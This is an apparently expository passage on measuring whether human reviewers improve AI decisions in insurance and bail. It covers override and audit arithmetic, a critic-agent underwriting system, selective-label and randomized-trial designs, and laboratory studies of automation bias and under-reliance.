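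Their remedy is to have experts mark a sample of passing answers before launch. The organization then picks the rule expected to release the most answers without review, among those that the sample shows, at a chosen level of confidence, to have an acceptable error rate. This takes a lot of marking, especially when comparing several rules. To show with 95% confidence that just one rule's error rate is below 5%, experts would have to mark 59 answers and find no mistakes, because a rule with a 5% error rate would pass that test just under 5% of the time.

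On questions about financial reports, the share of answers that the system could release without review rose from 2.50% to 24.17% as experts added more markings, and about 1.2% of the released answers were wrong. Even at the highest share, about three quarters of the questions were left to experts. Simpler rules based on consistently high scores either broke the 5% limit or released at most 1.3% of the answers.

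### Reviewing only denials

Suppose an AI assesses 1,000 claims and marks 200 for denial, 40 of them wrongly. A claims physician reviews only those 200. If the physician reverses half of the 40 wrong denials and 5% of the 160 correct ones, the review fixes 20 errors and introduces 8, a net gain of 12 correct decisions.

The physician never sees the other 800 claims, which were approved, so if 24 of those approvals are wrong, none is corrected. The physician also wrongly overturns 8 correct denials, which brings the total to 32 wrong approvals. This arrangement suits an insurer or regulator who thinks a wrong denial is much worse than a wrong approval.

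Limiting the review to denials also makes sense on accuracy alone. The AI in this example is right about 80% of its denials, so by the override formula the physician has to be more than four times as likely to override a wrong denial as a right one. The physician is ten times as likely. But the AI is right about 97% of its approvals, so the physician would have to be more than about 32 times as likely to override a wrong approval as a right one. If the physician reviewed approvals with the same override rates, they would correct 12 wrong ones and overturn about 39 right ones. Reviewing every claim would therefore turn a net gain of 12 correct decisions into a net loss of about 15.

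The argument for having physicians review only the AI's denials depends on those denials being less reliable than its approvals, and an insurer would have to check whether they are. If the AI approved claims too readily but rarely denied a valid one, physicians would be reviewing the decisions least likely to be wrong.

### Limits on overrides

Some organizations limit how far reviewers can depart from the AI. An insurer might allow an underwriter to move an applicant by only one risk class. This limits both the damage from a bad override and the benefit of a good one. If the AI has rated someone three classes too low, the underwriter can raise the rating by only one. A limit can also apply in just one direction, as at MassMutual, where underwriters could not offer a class better than the score allowed.

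A cap on the size of overrides makes most sense when reviewers' small adjustments are usually right and their large ones usually wrong, but the opposite is also plausible. An underwriter may want to move one applicant three risk classes because the file contains someone else's diagnosis, and another by a single class on a hunch. An insurer can check which pattern holds by comparing past overrides of different sizes with what happened afterward.

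Reviewers who must give written reasons can still override an AI finding, but doing so takes more work. The reasons help an auditor or appeal court see whether an override rested on information only the reviewer had or on a general impression. Accuracy rises if reviewers stop overriding findings on a hunch, but a tired reviewer may also let a wrong finding stand to avoid filling in a form.

Roy and Singh (2026), in *Agentic AI for Commercial Insurance Underwriting with Adversarial Self-Critique*, recommend structured procedures for overrides as a safeguard against automation bias. A procedure that demands reasons only for disagreement could increase that bias, because it makes agreeing with the AI easier. Asking for a short reason either way would avoid this but would add time to every case.

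### A second AI before the reviewer

Roy and Singh's own system is for commercial insurance, where an underwriter may spend hours reading a business's application, inspection reports and financial statements. It works in four steps:

1. A primary agent, running on Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4.5, reads the submission and retrieves relevant passages from the insurer's underwriting manual. It drafts a recommendation to insure the business, decline it or refer it, and cites a source for each supporting fact.
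2. A critic agent, running on the same model with different instructions, acts as a skeptical internal reviewer. It checks every stated fact against the file, looks for broken guidelines and unsupported assumptions, and poses at least one hypothetical scenario to test the recommendation.
3. The primary agent revises its recommendation once in response.
4. An underwriter sees the result with the evidence and reasoning, can question the system through a chat window, and then accepts, changes or overrides the recommendation.

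The software can't issue a policy itself. Its output format has no field for a binding decision, and it records an outcome only after the underwriter authorizes one.

In one test case, a restaurant stated on its application that it served no alcohol, but the attached menu listed a full bar. The primary agent missed the contradiction and recommended standard rates. The critic spotted it, and the revised recommendation made cover conditional on resolving it. A second reading can catch this kind of error because the evidence is already in the file.

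Roy and Singh tested the system on 500 cases from a dataset of underwriting conversations, of which 100 were simple, 250 medium and 150 complex. Experienced underwriters had agreed on the reference answers, and a senior reviewer had settled disputes.

| Measure | Primary agent alone | With critic |
|---|---|---|
| Recommendations matching the reference answer | 92% | 96% |
| Simple cases | 98% | 99% |
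| Medium cases | 93% | 97% |
| Complex cases | 85% | 93% |
| Risky businesses wrongly recommended for cover | 18 | 5 |
| Cases with invented or unsupported details | 11.3% | 3.8% |
| Median processing time | 15 minutes | 20 minutes |
| Computing cost per case | $0.29 | $0.55 |

The critic caught 87% of genuine problems, and about one in eight of its flags was a false alarm. Halving the errors for an extra 26 cents is a good bargain, at least on these cases, but the cases were curated, and Roy and Singh warn that performance on real submissions is likely to be lower. The reference answers also record what underwriters would decide, not whether the business later made costly claims. And because both agents run on the same model, they can miss the same problems. For example, neither fully recognized that a daycare on the premises triggered a special rule.

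Roy and Singh did not measure what the human underwriter added. They gave the manual process an accuracy of 100% "by definition" because underwriters' decisions were the reference answers, though they also mention a human benchmark of 98% for complex cases. They list the override rate among their measures but report no figure for it, and they don't say how accurate decisions were after an underwriter had reviewed the AI's recommendation. They say reviewers easily spotted and corrected the 1.5% of recommendations that conflicted with guidelines, but they don't report how many correct recommendations reviewers changed to incorrect ones.

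The 96% is therefore the accuracy of the AI alone. The value of the final human check is an assumption, and it may not hold. With the critic, about 20 of the 500 recommendations were wrong. An underwriter who corrected half of them would fix 10 cases, but wrongly changing 10 of the 480 correct ones, or about 2%, would cancel that gain. Without the critic, an underwriter who corrected half the errors could have wrongly changed more than 4% of the correct recommendations before lowering overall accuracy. The underwriter also has less time for each case, since reviewing the AI's work took five to ten minutes and the manual process took about two hours.

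### Audits after the decision

An auditor reviews decisions that have already taken effect. A random sample can reveal wrong approvals as well as wrong denials, including those the AI scored as certain. Auditing mainly helps future cases, though an insurer can still pay a claim it wrongly denied. A court can't give back the weeks a defendant spent in jail because of a wrong decision.

Random audits are poor at finding rare errors. In the denial example, 3% of approvals were wrong, so an audit of 100 approvals would find three on average. If it found none, the insurer could conclude with 95% confidence only that the error rate was below about 3%.

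Audits can also expose rubber-stamping. Roy and Singh recommend regularly comparing how often underwriters accept the AI's recommendations with how often those recommendations are right. If underwriters accept 99% and an audit finds that only 96% are right, they must have accepted wrong recommendations in at least 3% of cases. Matching rates don't show that underwriters are catching the errors, because underwriters who accept exactly 96% might be rejecting all the wrong recommendations or an equal number of right ones.

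Referral makes auditing more important. In the setting that *To Defer or Not to Defer* studies, the system gets feedback only on the cases that a person reviews. If it is wrong about a type of claim it always decides alone, the error may never be detected. Sending reviewers a small random sample of the cases the system is confident about, along with the uncertain ones, could reveal such errors.

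## How to measure whether review helped

To count a reviewer's mistakes, researchers need to know what would have happened if the decision had gone the other way. Often they can't find out, because the decision prevents them from observing that outcome. Several research designs get around this, but some measure what the AI adds to the human, while others measure what the human adds to the AI.

### Selective labels

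*Performative Prediction with Selective Labels* (2026) describes the general pattern, in which the decision-maker sees everyone's details but learns the outcome only for the people it accepts. For example, a court can count the released defendants who missed a hearing, but not the detained defendants who would have turned up.

An insurer has no claims record for the applicants it declined, so it can discover that it accepted bad risks but not that it turned away good ones. When a health insurer refuses to pay for an operation and the patient goes without, the patient's later health doesn't show whether the operation would have helped. Recovery after an approved operation doesn't show that the operation helped either, because the patient might have recovered without it.

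In *Advancing evaluation of AI systems when humans make the decisions*, D'Amour (2025) describes meeting this problem while advising a company that made very small loans. Repayment records showed whether loan officers had been right to approve someone the model would have refused, but there were no records for people the officers had refused and the model would have approved, because they never received a loan.

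Using only the accepted cases doesn't solve the problem. Suppose a judge releases 60 of 100 defendants who have the same risk score, and 12 of the 60 miss court. The judge may have detained the other 40 because they talked about leaving the state, which isn't in the file, so more than a fifth of them might have missed court if released. *Identification and Inference for Algorithmic Frontiers with Selective Labels* (2026) notes that private information of this kind makes selective labels harder to deal with.

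### When the recorded outcome is a poor guide

Some outcomes arrive too late to be much use. By the time enough policyholders have died to show whether a life insurer's underwriters improved on its model, the insurer will probably have replaced the model.

Other outcomes are stand-ins for what the decision-maker cares about. Courts want to know whether a defendant will commit a crime, but they record whether the police arrest him. Zanger-Tishler, Nyarko and Goel (2024), in *Risk scores, label bias, and everything but the kitchen sink*, show how this can mislead. If two people have identical arrest records but one lives in a more heavily policed neighborhood, that person probably committed fewer offenses. He may therefore be less likely to offend again, but he is more likely to be arrested for any new offense. A judge who releases him for this reason could be right about his risk of offending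 and still be marked wrong if the police rearrest him. Health data have a similar problem when researchers use spending on a patient to measure how much care the patient needs.

An outcome is also a poor test of a decision when the decision maker has goals other than reducing risk, such as punishment. *Algorithmic Recommendations and Human Discretion* (Angelova, Dobbie and Yang, 2023) studies a city where the law requires bail judges to consider only the risk that a defendant will miss court or be arrested again, so this is less of a problem there.

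Ben-Michael and colleagues count cash bail as correct if the person would have missed court or been arrested after release on a signature bond. But some of these people would miss court or be arrested even with cash bail, so it would not prevent the outcome. Telling them apart from people whom cash bail would have stopped requires stronger assumptions.

### Showing the AI's finding in a random half of cases

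The cleanest way to learn what the AI adds is to show its finding to the reviewer in randomly chosen cases and hide it in the rest. In Dane County, the judge saw the PSA in even-numbered cases but not in odd-numbered ones. Ben-Michael and colleagues prove that such a trial can measure the difference in error rates between a human with the AI and a human alone, even though it can't measure either error rate on its own.

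To keep the derivation simple, call a signature bond "release" and cash bail "detention", although some people do pay cash bail and go home. The judge can make two kinds of error:

error rate = P(released, bad outcome) + P(detained, would have had a good outcome)

The court can't observe the last term. But everyone who would have a good outcome if released is either released or detained, so:

P(good outcome if released) = P(released, good outcome) + P(detained, would have had a good outcome)

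Rearranging this and substituting it into the first equation gives:

error rate = P(released, bad outcome) − P(released, good outcome) + P(good outcome if released)

The court can observe the first two terms. The third is unknown, but it depends only on the defendants, not on the judge's decisions. Because cases were randomly assigned to include the AI's finding or not, the third term is the same in both halves of the trial, apart from random variation, and cancels out when researchers subtract one error rate from the other.

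Here is a hypothetical trial with 1,000 defendants in each half:

| | AI hidden | AI shown |
|---|---|---|
| Released, missed court | 140 | 105 |
| Released, appeared | 560 | 545 |
| Detained | 300 | 350 |
| First row minus second row | −420 | −440 |

Showing the judge the AI's finding led to 20 fewer errors per 1,000 cases, whether 700 or 800 of every 1,000 defendants would have appeared in court if released. If 700 would have appeared, the judge made 280 errors without the finding and 260 with it. If 800 would have appeared, the judge made 380 errors without it and 360 with it.

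Missed hearings fell by a quarter in this example, but that exaggerates the benefit because the judge also released fewer people. A judge who detained 50 more of the original 700 at random would prevent about ten missed hearings but also detain about 40 people who would have appeared. D'Amour shows that the change in the error rate can be calculated from two figures researchers already compare, the release rate and the share of all defendants who are released and have a bad outcome. If both kinds of error are weighted equally, the change in the error rate is twice the change in that share, minus the change in the release rate. Here that is 2 × (−3.5) − (−5), or −2 percentage points.

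The same data can be used with other weights for the two errors. The AI prevented 35 wrong releases but caused 15 needless detentions, so it was worth showing unless a needless detention is more than about 2.3 times as bad as a missed hearing.

Small improvements are hard to detect this way. With 2,000 cases in all, slightly more than in Dane County, the 95% confidence interval for this example would run from about eight points fewer errors to four points more. The trial would need roughly 9,400 cases in each half to detect a two-point improvement. A trial that finds no significant effect may therefore have missed a modest one.

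The derivation also requires the trial to be single-blind, meaning that the AI's finding can affect the outcome only by changing the decision. If the judge tells a defendant that the AI predicts he will miss court, the defendant might try harder to appear. The share of people who would appear if released would then differ between the two halves, and the third term would no longer cancel.

A judge could break this assumption without mentioning the AI. Dane County's judge could add conditions to a release, such as monitoring or drug testing, but Ben-Michael and colleagues leave these conditions out of their analysis. If a high score led the judge to add monitoring to a signature bond, "released" would mean something different in the two halves.

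### Why AI alone can only be bounded

Whether the judge adds anything to the AI is harder to measure, because in Dane County the AI never decided a case alone.

Researchers can calculate what the AI would have recommended in every case. When the AI agrees with the judge, both are right or both are wrong, so the case doesn't affect the comparison. When the judge released someone the AI would have detained, the outcome shows which was right. When the judge detained someone the AI would have released, researchers can't tell which was right because nobody knows what that person would have done.

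Suppose that, in 1,000 cases, the judge released 200 people whom the AI would have detained, and 50 of them missed court. The AI would have been right about those 50 and wrong about the other 150, so it would have made 100 more errors than the judge in these cases. Suppose also that the judge detained 80 people whom the AI would have released. If all 80 would have missed court, the AI would have made 180 more errors than the judge in total. If all 80 would have appeared, it would have made 20 more. The trial can't show where in that range the true number lies, but the AI alone would have made more errors than the judge either way.

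If both kinds of error count equally, the range is twice as wide as the share of cases in which the judge detained someone the AI would have released. In Dane County, when the judge worked without the PSA, 9.4% of all cases ended in cash bail although the formula recommended a signature bond. That would make the range about 19 percentage points wide, but Ben-Michael and colleagues narrow it by combining data from both halves of the trial.

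This method works for any AI that can produce a recommendation from the recorded facts, including one that did not exist during the trial. Ben-Michael and colleagues used it to test Llama 3, an open-weight language model, on the Dane County cases. A court could test a newer model the same way, but would learn only how the model would do alone. Finding out how judges would respond to its advice would take another trial.

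Where the law allows an AI to decide alone, an organization can measure the reviewer's contribution directly. An insurer that already approves some claims automatically could send a random half of those claims to a physician first. If the insurer could observe whether each paid claim was valid, it could then calculate the difference in error rates between a physician working with the AI and the AI alone.

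### Comparing strict and lenient judges

Many courts assign cases to whichever judge is on duty. If this assignment is close to random, strict and lenient judges see similar defendants, so researchers can use the lenient judges' cases to learn what happens to people whom the strict judges would have detained. Angelova and colleagues use this method to compare the decisions of judges assisted by AI with those of AI alone, without running an experiment.

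Their method starts with all defendants at or below some risk score. Suppose these make up 75% of defendants, and that three judges release different shares of them:

| Share of the low-scoring group released | Misconduct among those released |
|---|---|
| 70% | 10% |
| 80% | 12% |
| 90% | 14% |

Extending the line to a judge who releases all of them gives a misconduct rate of 16%, an estimate of what would happen if the algorithm decided alone and released everyone up to that score. Researchers can compare this with the misconduct rate for a judge who also releases 75% of defendants but chooses them with the algorithm's advice. If 14% of the people she releases commit misconduct, her overrides have improved on the algorithm, and if 18% do, they have made things worse.

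Comparing a judge with the algorithm at the same release rate separates skill from leniency. If she overrides the algorithm only because she wants to release more people, the people she releases will have the same misconduct rate as those released by an algorithm set to release that many. The rates will differ only if she is better or worse than the algorithm at telling who is risky.

The extended line is the weak point, because no judge in this example released more than 90% of the low-scoring group and the estimate for the last tenth is a guess. If none of those people would have committed misconduct, the true figure would be 12.6%, and if all of them would have, it would be 22.6%. Angelova and colleagues check their results by fitting different kinds of line. They also try extending the line only as far as the most lenient judge and calculating bounds for the remaining defendants. Finally,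 they repeat the analysis with other definitions of misconduct and for different groups of defendants, in case judges were pursuing goals that the main measure leaves out.

Insurers could use the same method if they assign files by rota. The method would fail if they gave the hardest files to their most experienced underwriters, because an underwriter's results would then partly reflect the difficulty of the files.

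### Expert labels and before-and-after comparisons

Independent experts can label every case, including the refused ones, which avoids the problem of selective labels. This suits disputes about whether a treatment was medically necessary under a policy, because the patient's later health may not settle them. An insurer can also give the same files to physicians with and without the AI, then compare the accuracy of the AI alone, physicians alone, and physicians using the AI.

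The result, however, measures agreement with the experts. If the experts see the AI's finding before they label a case, they may anchor on it. If they are the same people whose decisions are being tested, their decisions count as correct by definition, which is why Roy and Singh's underwriting test could not show what the underwriters added. *Tackling algorithmic bias and promoting transparency in health datasets*, a set of consensus recommendations, advises documenting who chose the labels and how they produced them, and flagging labels that depended on individual discretion, because these carry a high risk of bias. Appeals are an incomplete substitute for expert labels because they cover only the denials that people contest.

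Comparing results before and after an organization introduces an AI is easy, but it is the weakest of these designs. The subtraction in the derivation worked because randomization made the two groups of defendants alike, whereas defendants in one year may differ from those in the next. In the hypothetical trial, the AI reduced errors by two percentage points, so a two-point change in the share of defendants who would appear if released could hide that effect or double it. If several courts adopt the AI at different times, researchers can compare the early adopters with courts that have not yet adopted it, which at least accounts for trends that affect them all.

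### When reviewers change during the trial

A randomized trial can also mislead, because a judge who sees the AI's finding in half of her cases may not treat it as she would if she saw it in all of them. Ben-Michael and colleagues assume that seeing the finding in one case doesn't affect decisions in later ones. *Evaluating Prediction-based Interventions with Human Decision Makers In Mind* (Raji and Liu, 2025) examines what happens if that assumption is wrong.

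Suppose when a judge and the AI disagree, she follows the AI 20% of the time if she rarely sees its recommendations and 60% of the time if she sees them in every case. In a trial that shows them in half of her cases, she might follow the AI 40% of the time. If always following the AI would raise her detention rate by ten percentage points, the trial would find a rise of four points, but full use would raise it by six. A trial can also overstate the effect. A judge who grows tired of high-risk warnings will see fewer of them during the trial, so she may follow the AI more often than in normal use.

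Raji and Liu simulated such behavior using the Dane County data. Changing how often the simulated judges saw the PSA altered its estimated effect on decisions by up to ten times for non-white women, but had little effect for white men. Because they built the behavior into the simulation, the results show how large the bias could be, not that the real judge behaved this way. The original researchers tested for spillovers between cases and found no significant ones. But Raji and Liu point out that this test could not detect a judge who responds to the overall share of cases with a visible score, because it shuffled the order of the cases while keeping that share the same.

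Most trials ignore the problem. Wang and Baiocchi (2026), in *Evaluating Algorithm-Assisted Human Decision-Making Over Repeated Algorithm Exposure*, reviewed 274 randomized trials of algorithmic assistance and found that only 51 dealt with changes in behavior over time. They propose measuring four effects:

| Effect | Reviewers compared at the same point in time |
|---|---|
| Global | Those who have always had the AI and those who have never had it |
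| Immediate | Those seeing it for the first time and those who have never had it |
| Habituation | Those who have always had it and those seeing it for the first time |
| Skilling | Those who have just lost it and those who have never had it |

The global effect is the sum of the immediate and habituation effects. If an AI at first raises claims reviewers' accuracy by four points, but growing used to it lowers it by six, the global effect is a loss of two points. A week-long trial might measure only the gain. A negative skilling effect would mean that reviewers had become worse at deciding unaided, which matters to an organization that relies on them when the software fails.

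Reviewers can become more accurate by deferring more to an AI. Suppose the AI is right 90% of the time, and regular use makes reviewers 20 percentage points more likely to agree with it, whether it is right or wrong. Their accuracy rises by 16 points, because they adopt far more right answers than wrong ones. In Wang and Baiocchi's model, a long trial that showed the AI in a random half of cases would capture only half of that gain.

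To measure all four effects, Wang and Baiocchi propose randomizing reviewers instead of cases. Some would always have the AI, some would never have it, and others would start or stop using it at staggered times. In their simulations of growing deference, this design estimated the average global effect more accurately than randomizing cases only if there were enough reviewers: more than about 175 when past exposure had a strong influence, and more than about 3,700 when it had a weak one. A large insurer might reach the smaller number, but a county with one bail judge could not. An organization that only wants the global effect can do better by giving the AI to a random half of its reviewers for the whole trial.

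### What to record

An organization that can't run a trial can still keep records that let someone check its reviewers later. The table lists the minimum records needed, using the earlier bail example of the man who missed court because he was in hospital.

| Record | In the bail example | What it makes possible |
|---|---|---|
| The AI's finding | Cash bail | Counting overrides and testing the AI alone |
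| The reviewer's first view | Signature bond | Detecting automation bias |
| The final decision | Signature bond | Measuring the result of the whole system |
| The reason | He was in hospital on the missed date | Checking whether overrides rest on private information |
| The outcome, for a random sample of cases | He came back to court | Counting right and wrong decisions |

The system should save every finding, even those the reviewer doesn't see, along with the software version that produced it. Otherwise nobody can later compare the two halves of a trial or check the cases the AI decided alone.

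Organizations are most likely to leave out the reviewer's first view, formed before seeing the AI's recommendation, and it is the hardest item to reconstruct. D'Amour points out that researchers can't rerun a person on old cases as they can an AI. Once a claims physician has seen the AI's recommendation, no one can find out what she would have decided without it. An insurer could limit the extra work by asking for a first view on only a random sample of files.

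The outcome sample must include cases where the reviewer agreed with the AI, because those include the errors the reviewer missed. Refused cases have no outcome, so an independent expert can label them instead. The sample must also be large. If an AI is right 96% of the time, 500 sampled cases will contain only about 20 of its errors. A reviewer who corrected ten of those would appear to catch half, but the 95% confidence interval would run from about 27% to 73%.

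## Laboratory experiments on people advised by AI

In a laboratory, researchers can use cases whose outcomes they already know. They can give the same cases to people with an AI's advice, to people without it, and to the AI alone, then count the mistakes in each group. Hundreds of experiments have done at least part of this. People usually do better with the AI than without it, but often worse than the AI alone.

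### The pooled results

Some experiments measure accuracy, others error or quality, so a review that pools them needs a common scale. Vaccaro and colleagues use Hedges' *g*, which is roughly:

*g* = (average of one group − average of the other) / standard deviation

The standard deviation measures how much scores vary from person to person, and the full formula includes a slight correction for small samples. In the earlier example, an underwriter classified 70 of 100 applicants correctly when working alone and 76 when advised by a model, which classified 80 correctly by itself. If underwriters' scores have a standard deviation of 10, the combination has a *g* of 0.6 compared with the underwriter alone and −0.4 compared with the model alone.

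The October 2026 averages for generative AI were similar, at 0.53 compared with people alone and −0.35 compared with the better of people alone and AI alone. The second average is less certain because it comes from 54 experiments, while the first comes from 451. Its 95% confidence interval runs from −0.52 to −0.18, and leaving out eight unusual experiments changes it to −0.20. In both sets, more than 90% of the variation in results reflects real differences between experiments rather than chance.

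Vaccaro and colleagues looked for features that might explain those differences. AI helped people more when it was better at the task than they were, when the two divided the work, and when the participants were not crowdworkers (people who do small paid tasks online). These findings are tentative because the features overlap and the researchers did not correct for testing so many of them.

AI agents also did most of the reviewing. They searched for papers, decided which to include and extracted the numbers. Vaccaro and colleagues checked 30 papers at each stage, and a second AI, from a different company, agreed with 90% of the screening decisions and 83% of the decisions on full papers. The second AI found no wrong figures in another 30 papers. The researchers call their own checks a "sanity check" and want larger independent ones. They also found larger gains over people alone in smaller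 experiments, which can happen when small studies with disappointing results go unpublished.

The 2026 review excludes simple predictive models and rule-based aids, so it doesn't cover formulas like the PSA. An earlier review, *When Are Combinations of Humans and AI Useful?* (Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone, 2024), pooled 370 results from 106 experiments published between January 2020 and June 2023. It mostly covered older, non-generative AI. People with AI again beat people alone (*g* = 0.64) but did worse than either people alone or AI alone, whichever was better (*g* = −0.23).

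That second average combines two opposite results. When people alone were better than the AI, the combination beat both (*g* = 0.46), but when the AI was better, adding a person made the result worse (*g* = −0.54). One team found both patterns using the same interface and an AI that was right 73% of the time. On bird photographs, people were right 81% of the time alone and 90% with the AI. On fake hotel reviews, they were right 55% of the time alone and 69% with the AI, so they would have done better to accept all its answers. Vaccaro and colleagues suggest that people who are good at a task are also good at judging when to trust the AI. If so, reviewers are least able to correct an AI on tasks where it outperforms people, which are the tasks where an organization has most reason to use one.

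### Risk scores and lay people

Green and Chen (2019), in *Disparate Interactions*, tested 554 American crowdworkers on predictions about real defendants. They trained a model on felony cases using each defendant's age, type of offense and record, and it had an AUC of 0.67, similar to tools used in courts. Each participant read short profiles of 25 defendants and estimated, in steps of 10%, the chance that the defendant would miss court or be arrested if released. A randomly chosen group also saw the model's estimate.

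Each prediction's score was 1 − (prediction − outcome)², where the outcome is 1 if the defendant missed court or was arrested and 0 otherwise. A perfect prediction scores 1, and a prediction of 50% always scores 0.75.

| Who made the predictions | Average score | False positive rate |
|---|---|---|
| People alone | 0.756 | 17.7% |
| People with the model | 0.786 | 14.8% |
| Model alone | 0.807 | 10.1% |

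The model's advice closed about three fifths of the gap in average score, but fewer than a quarter of the people who saw the advice outscored the model. The scores were also unimpressive. About 30% of the released defendants in the full dataset missed court or were arrested, so answering "30%" every time without reading a profile would have scored about 0.79 on that dataset.

The participants also treated black and white defendants differently. The profiles showed race, which the model did not use. When the model's estimate was higher than people's unaided estimates, it influenced their predictions 26% more strongly for black defendants than for white defendants. Participants went above the model's estimate in 30% of predictions about black defendants and 22% of those about white defendants. Much of that gap arose because they gave extra weight to prior arrests and convictions, which the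 model had already counted.

In *Human Decision Making with Machine Assistance*, Grgić-Hlača, Engel and Gummadi (2019) asked 103 people, most of whom had served on a jury, whether each of 50 defendants from Broward County, Florida, would reoffend within two years. After each answer, participants saw a simple statistical model's prediction, learned that the model was right 68% of the time, and could change their answer. Their accuracy rose only from 60.2% to 61.6%. They disagreed with the model in 1,458 cases and switched to its answer in 340 of them.

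The researchers then tried to make the advice more effective, with 20 people in each condition. Participants did not follow the model more when they were told the true outcome after every case or paid for correct predictions, but they did when they were paid to agree with it. Accuracy reached 64.5% in the condition with the largest penalty for wrongly departing from the model, still below the model's own accuracy.

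Later studies tested how well people answered professional questions with help from language models. Recchia, Mangat and colleagues (2025), in *Confirmation bias*, gave 192 online participants questions on contract law, evidence law, medicine and the grammar of Lojban, an invented language. They answered each question, discussed it with GPT-3.5, an early OpenAI model, and answered again. The researchers chose the questions so that the model alone would get exactly 75% right. People got 55% right alone and 71% after the conversation, so they again improved but did worse than the model alone. GPT-3.5 is far behind current models, so the percentages are out of date.

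### Why people fall short of the AI

People appear to lose more accuracy by rejecting correct AI advice (under-reliance) than by accepting wrong advice (automation bias). In *Beyond AI advice*, Berger, Analytis and colleagues (2026) reanalyzed more than 41,000 judgments by 1,229 people in ten datasets, including dermatologists diagnosing skin lesions and participants predicting rearrest. The AI was right 77% of the time. It correctly disagreed with the person's own answer in 21% of cases, and people switched to its answer in only 34% of those. It wrongly disagreed in 13% of cases, and people kept their own correct answer in 80% of those. Out of every 100 cases, people got about 14 wrong by rejecting correct advice and fewer than three wrong by accepting wrong advice.

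The *International AI Safety Report 2026* describes a randomized experiment on automation bias in which 2,784 people labeled data with an AI's suggestions. Participants corrected fewer of the AI's errors when a correction took extra effort or when they viewed AI favorably. Expertise may protect against automation bias. *Survey for Categorising Explainable AI Studies Using Data Analysis Task Frameworks* (2025) compares nine studies that found the bias with four that didn't. All four had tested experts on tasks like those in their own work, while many of the nine had tested crowdworkers with little reason to check carefully.

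To use advice well, people also need to know how often they and the AI are wrong. In Green and Chen's experiment, participants who were more confident performed worse, and participants' ratings of the model's accuracy were unrelated to how well it had done on the defendants they saw. In a second experiment by Recchia and colleagues, participants researched GPT-4's answers online and became more confident in them, even when the answers were wrong.

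Explanations can make wrong advice more convincing as well as right advice. *AI Watchdog* (2026) cites five studies, with 731 participants in all, in which explanations reduced reliance on wrong advice only when checking the answer took less effort than working it out. An explanation that points an underwriter to a prescription meets that condition, but one that lists the factors behind a mortality score probably doesn't. In one of the datasets that Berger and colleagues reanalyzed, expert dermatologists were no more accurate with explained advice than with advice alone.

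The 2024 meta-analysis found that explanations from the AI had no significant effect, while the 2026 meta-analysis found larger gains over people alone when the AI gave explanations. But explanations could raise accuracy just by making people defer more to an AI that is usually right, so the larger gains don't show that explanations helped anyone spot the AI's errors.

People may also reject good advice because they worry how accepting it will look to others. Almog (2025), in *Barriers to AI Adoption*, hired 450 freelancers on Upwork to sort blurred images into 16 categories. Workers chose a category, saw the recommendation of an AI that was right 85% of the time, and could switch to it. They knew that a personnel specialist would evaluate them and that good evaluations improved their chances of being rehired at double pay. The specialist would see every worker's final accuracy, and for some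 workers would also see how often they had switched to the AI's answer.

| | Switching hidden | Switching visible |
|---|---|---|
| Images on which workers switched to the AI's answer | 30.5% | 26.2% |
| Final accuracy | 79.1% | 76.4% |

Both groups would have been right 85% of the time if they had accepted every recommendation. Workers whose switching was visible used the AI less, even though they knew the specialist had been told to judge them only on how accurate they were likely to be in the same job with the same AI. Telling them that the specialist knew about their good track records made no difference. Their worry about being seen to switch was reasonable: when Almog later asked rehired workers to rate one another, they penalized three extra switches to the AI slightly more than one wrong answer. In a companion experiment, *AI Recommendations and Non-instrumental Image Concerns* (2025),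 people used the AI less even when others' opinions of them had no effect on their pay.

This makes it harder to use acceptance rates to detect rubber-stamping. If an insurer shows managers how often each underwriter agrees with the AI, underwriters may feel pushed to override it just for appearances. They would have less reason to do so if the insurer measured whether their overrides were right.

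### Which remedies worked

Most of the remedies researchers have tested aim to make people think before accepting an AI's answer, an approach usually called cognitive forcing. The simplest version requires people to give their own answer first. *AI Watchdog* describes such methods as more reliable than explanations at reducing automation bias in one-off decisions. Another method requires people to consider why the AI might be wrong. *An Experimental Comparison of Cognitive Forcing Functions for Execution Plans* (2026) cites an experiment in which this reduced reliance on wrong advice, though the most effective designs were often the ones people found most frustrating.

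*AI Watchdog* reports the test closest to a court's work, in which three forcing methods failed to reduce bias from AI recommendations among 373 participants making decisions about the risk of violence in psychiatry. The methods were least effective for people who don't enjoy effortful thinking. Forcing methods also target automation bias, which caused a smaller loss than under-reliance in the data that Berger and colleagues analyzed. If committing to an answer makes people defend it, having them judge before they see the AI's advice could reduce automation bias but worsen under-reliance.

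Recchia and colleagues showed half their participants the model's best argument for each of the two possible answers before the conversation. These participants were more accurate on the questions the model got wrong. Their overall accuracy was 73%, compared with 69% for the others, but the difference was not statistically significant, and their stated probabilities were slightly less accurate. Seeing both arguments made them more cautious about the model's answer whether it was right or wrong.

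Having the AI cite its sources and warning people about its errors are simpler to introduce. *Enhancing Understanding of Language Models with Varied Explanations* (2026) cites a question-answering experiment in which people relied less on wrong answers when the AI listed its sources. *Warning people about the risk of AI error* reports three experiments with a fictitious medical AI, in which people adopted less of the AI's bias when they were warned. A warning is most useful when the AI makes a known kind of mistake. A general warning could also lead people to reject more of the AI's right answers.

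Berger and colleagues instead tested a majority vote of two people and an AI, in which nobody has to judge the AI's advice. One person and the AI assess the case separately. If they agree, their answer is the decision, and if they disagree, a second person decides without seeing the AI's answer.

This method beat ordinary AI advice in all ten datasets, by an average of 4.45 percentage points. The second person sided with the AI in 71% of the disagreements where the AI was right, about twice as often as people accepted correct advice that contradicted them. But the second person rejected the AI's answer in only 47% of the disagreements where it was wrong, so the method did worse on the AI's mistakes. Berger and colleagues calculated these results by combining judgments people had already made, and did not test the method with working teams. The method would have needed a second person in 22%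 to 49% of cases.

Even this method can be less accurate than a very accurate AI alone. Suppose two people are each right 70% of the time, the AI is right 80% of the time, and their mistakes are independent. The vote is then right 82.6% of the time. If the AI improves to 90%, the vote is right only 86.8% of the time. By the override formula, the two people add accuracy only if the AI is right less than about 84% of the time.

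### What laboratory tasks leave out

Green and Chen's participants saw the five facts the model used, plus the defendant's race and gender. They had no additional records, such as a hospital record explaining a missed court date, so they could improve on the model only by weighing almost the same facts better. Experiments like this test reviewers who have no private information.

Results can be better when participants have information the AI lacks. In a 2022 experiment by Bowman and colleagues, people who questioned a language model did better than either people or the model alone. Recchia and colleagues reanalyzed the data and concluded that participants had probably gained from knowing some answers the model lacked. They expect that advantage to shrink as models' general knowledge grows. But a model with more general knowledge will still lack information such as what a defendant says at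 a hearing, unless someone records it.

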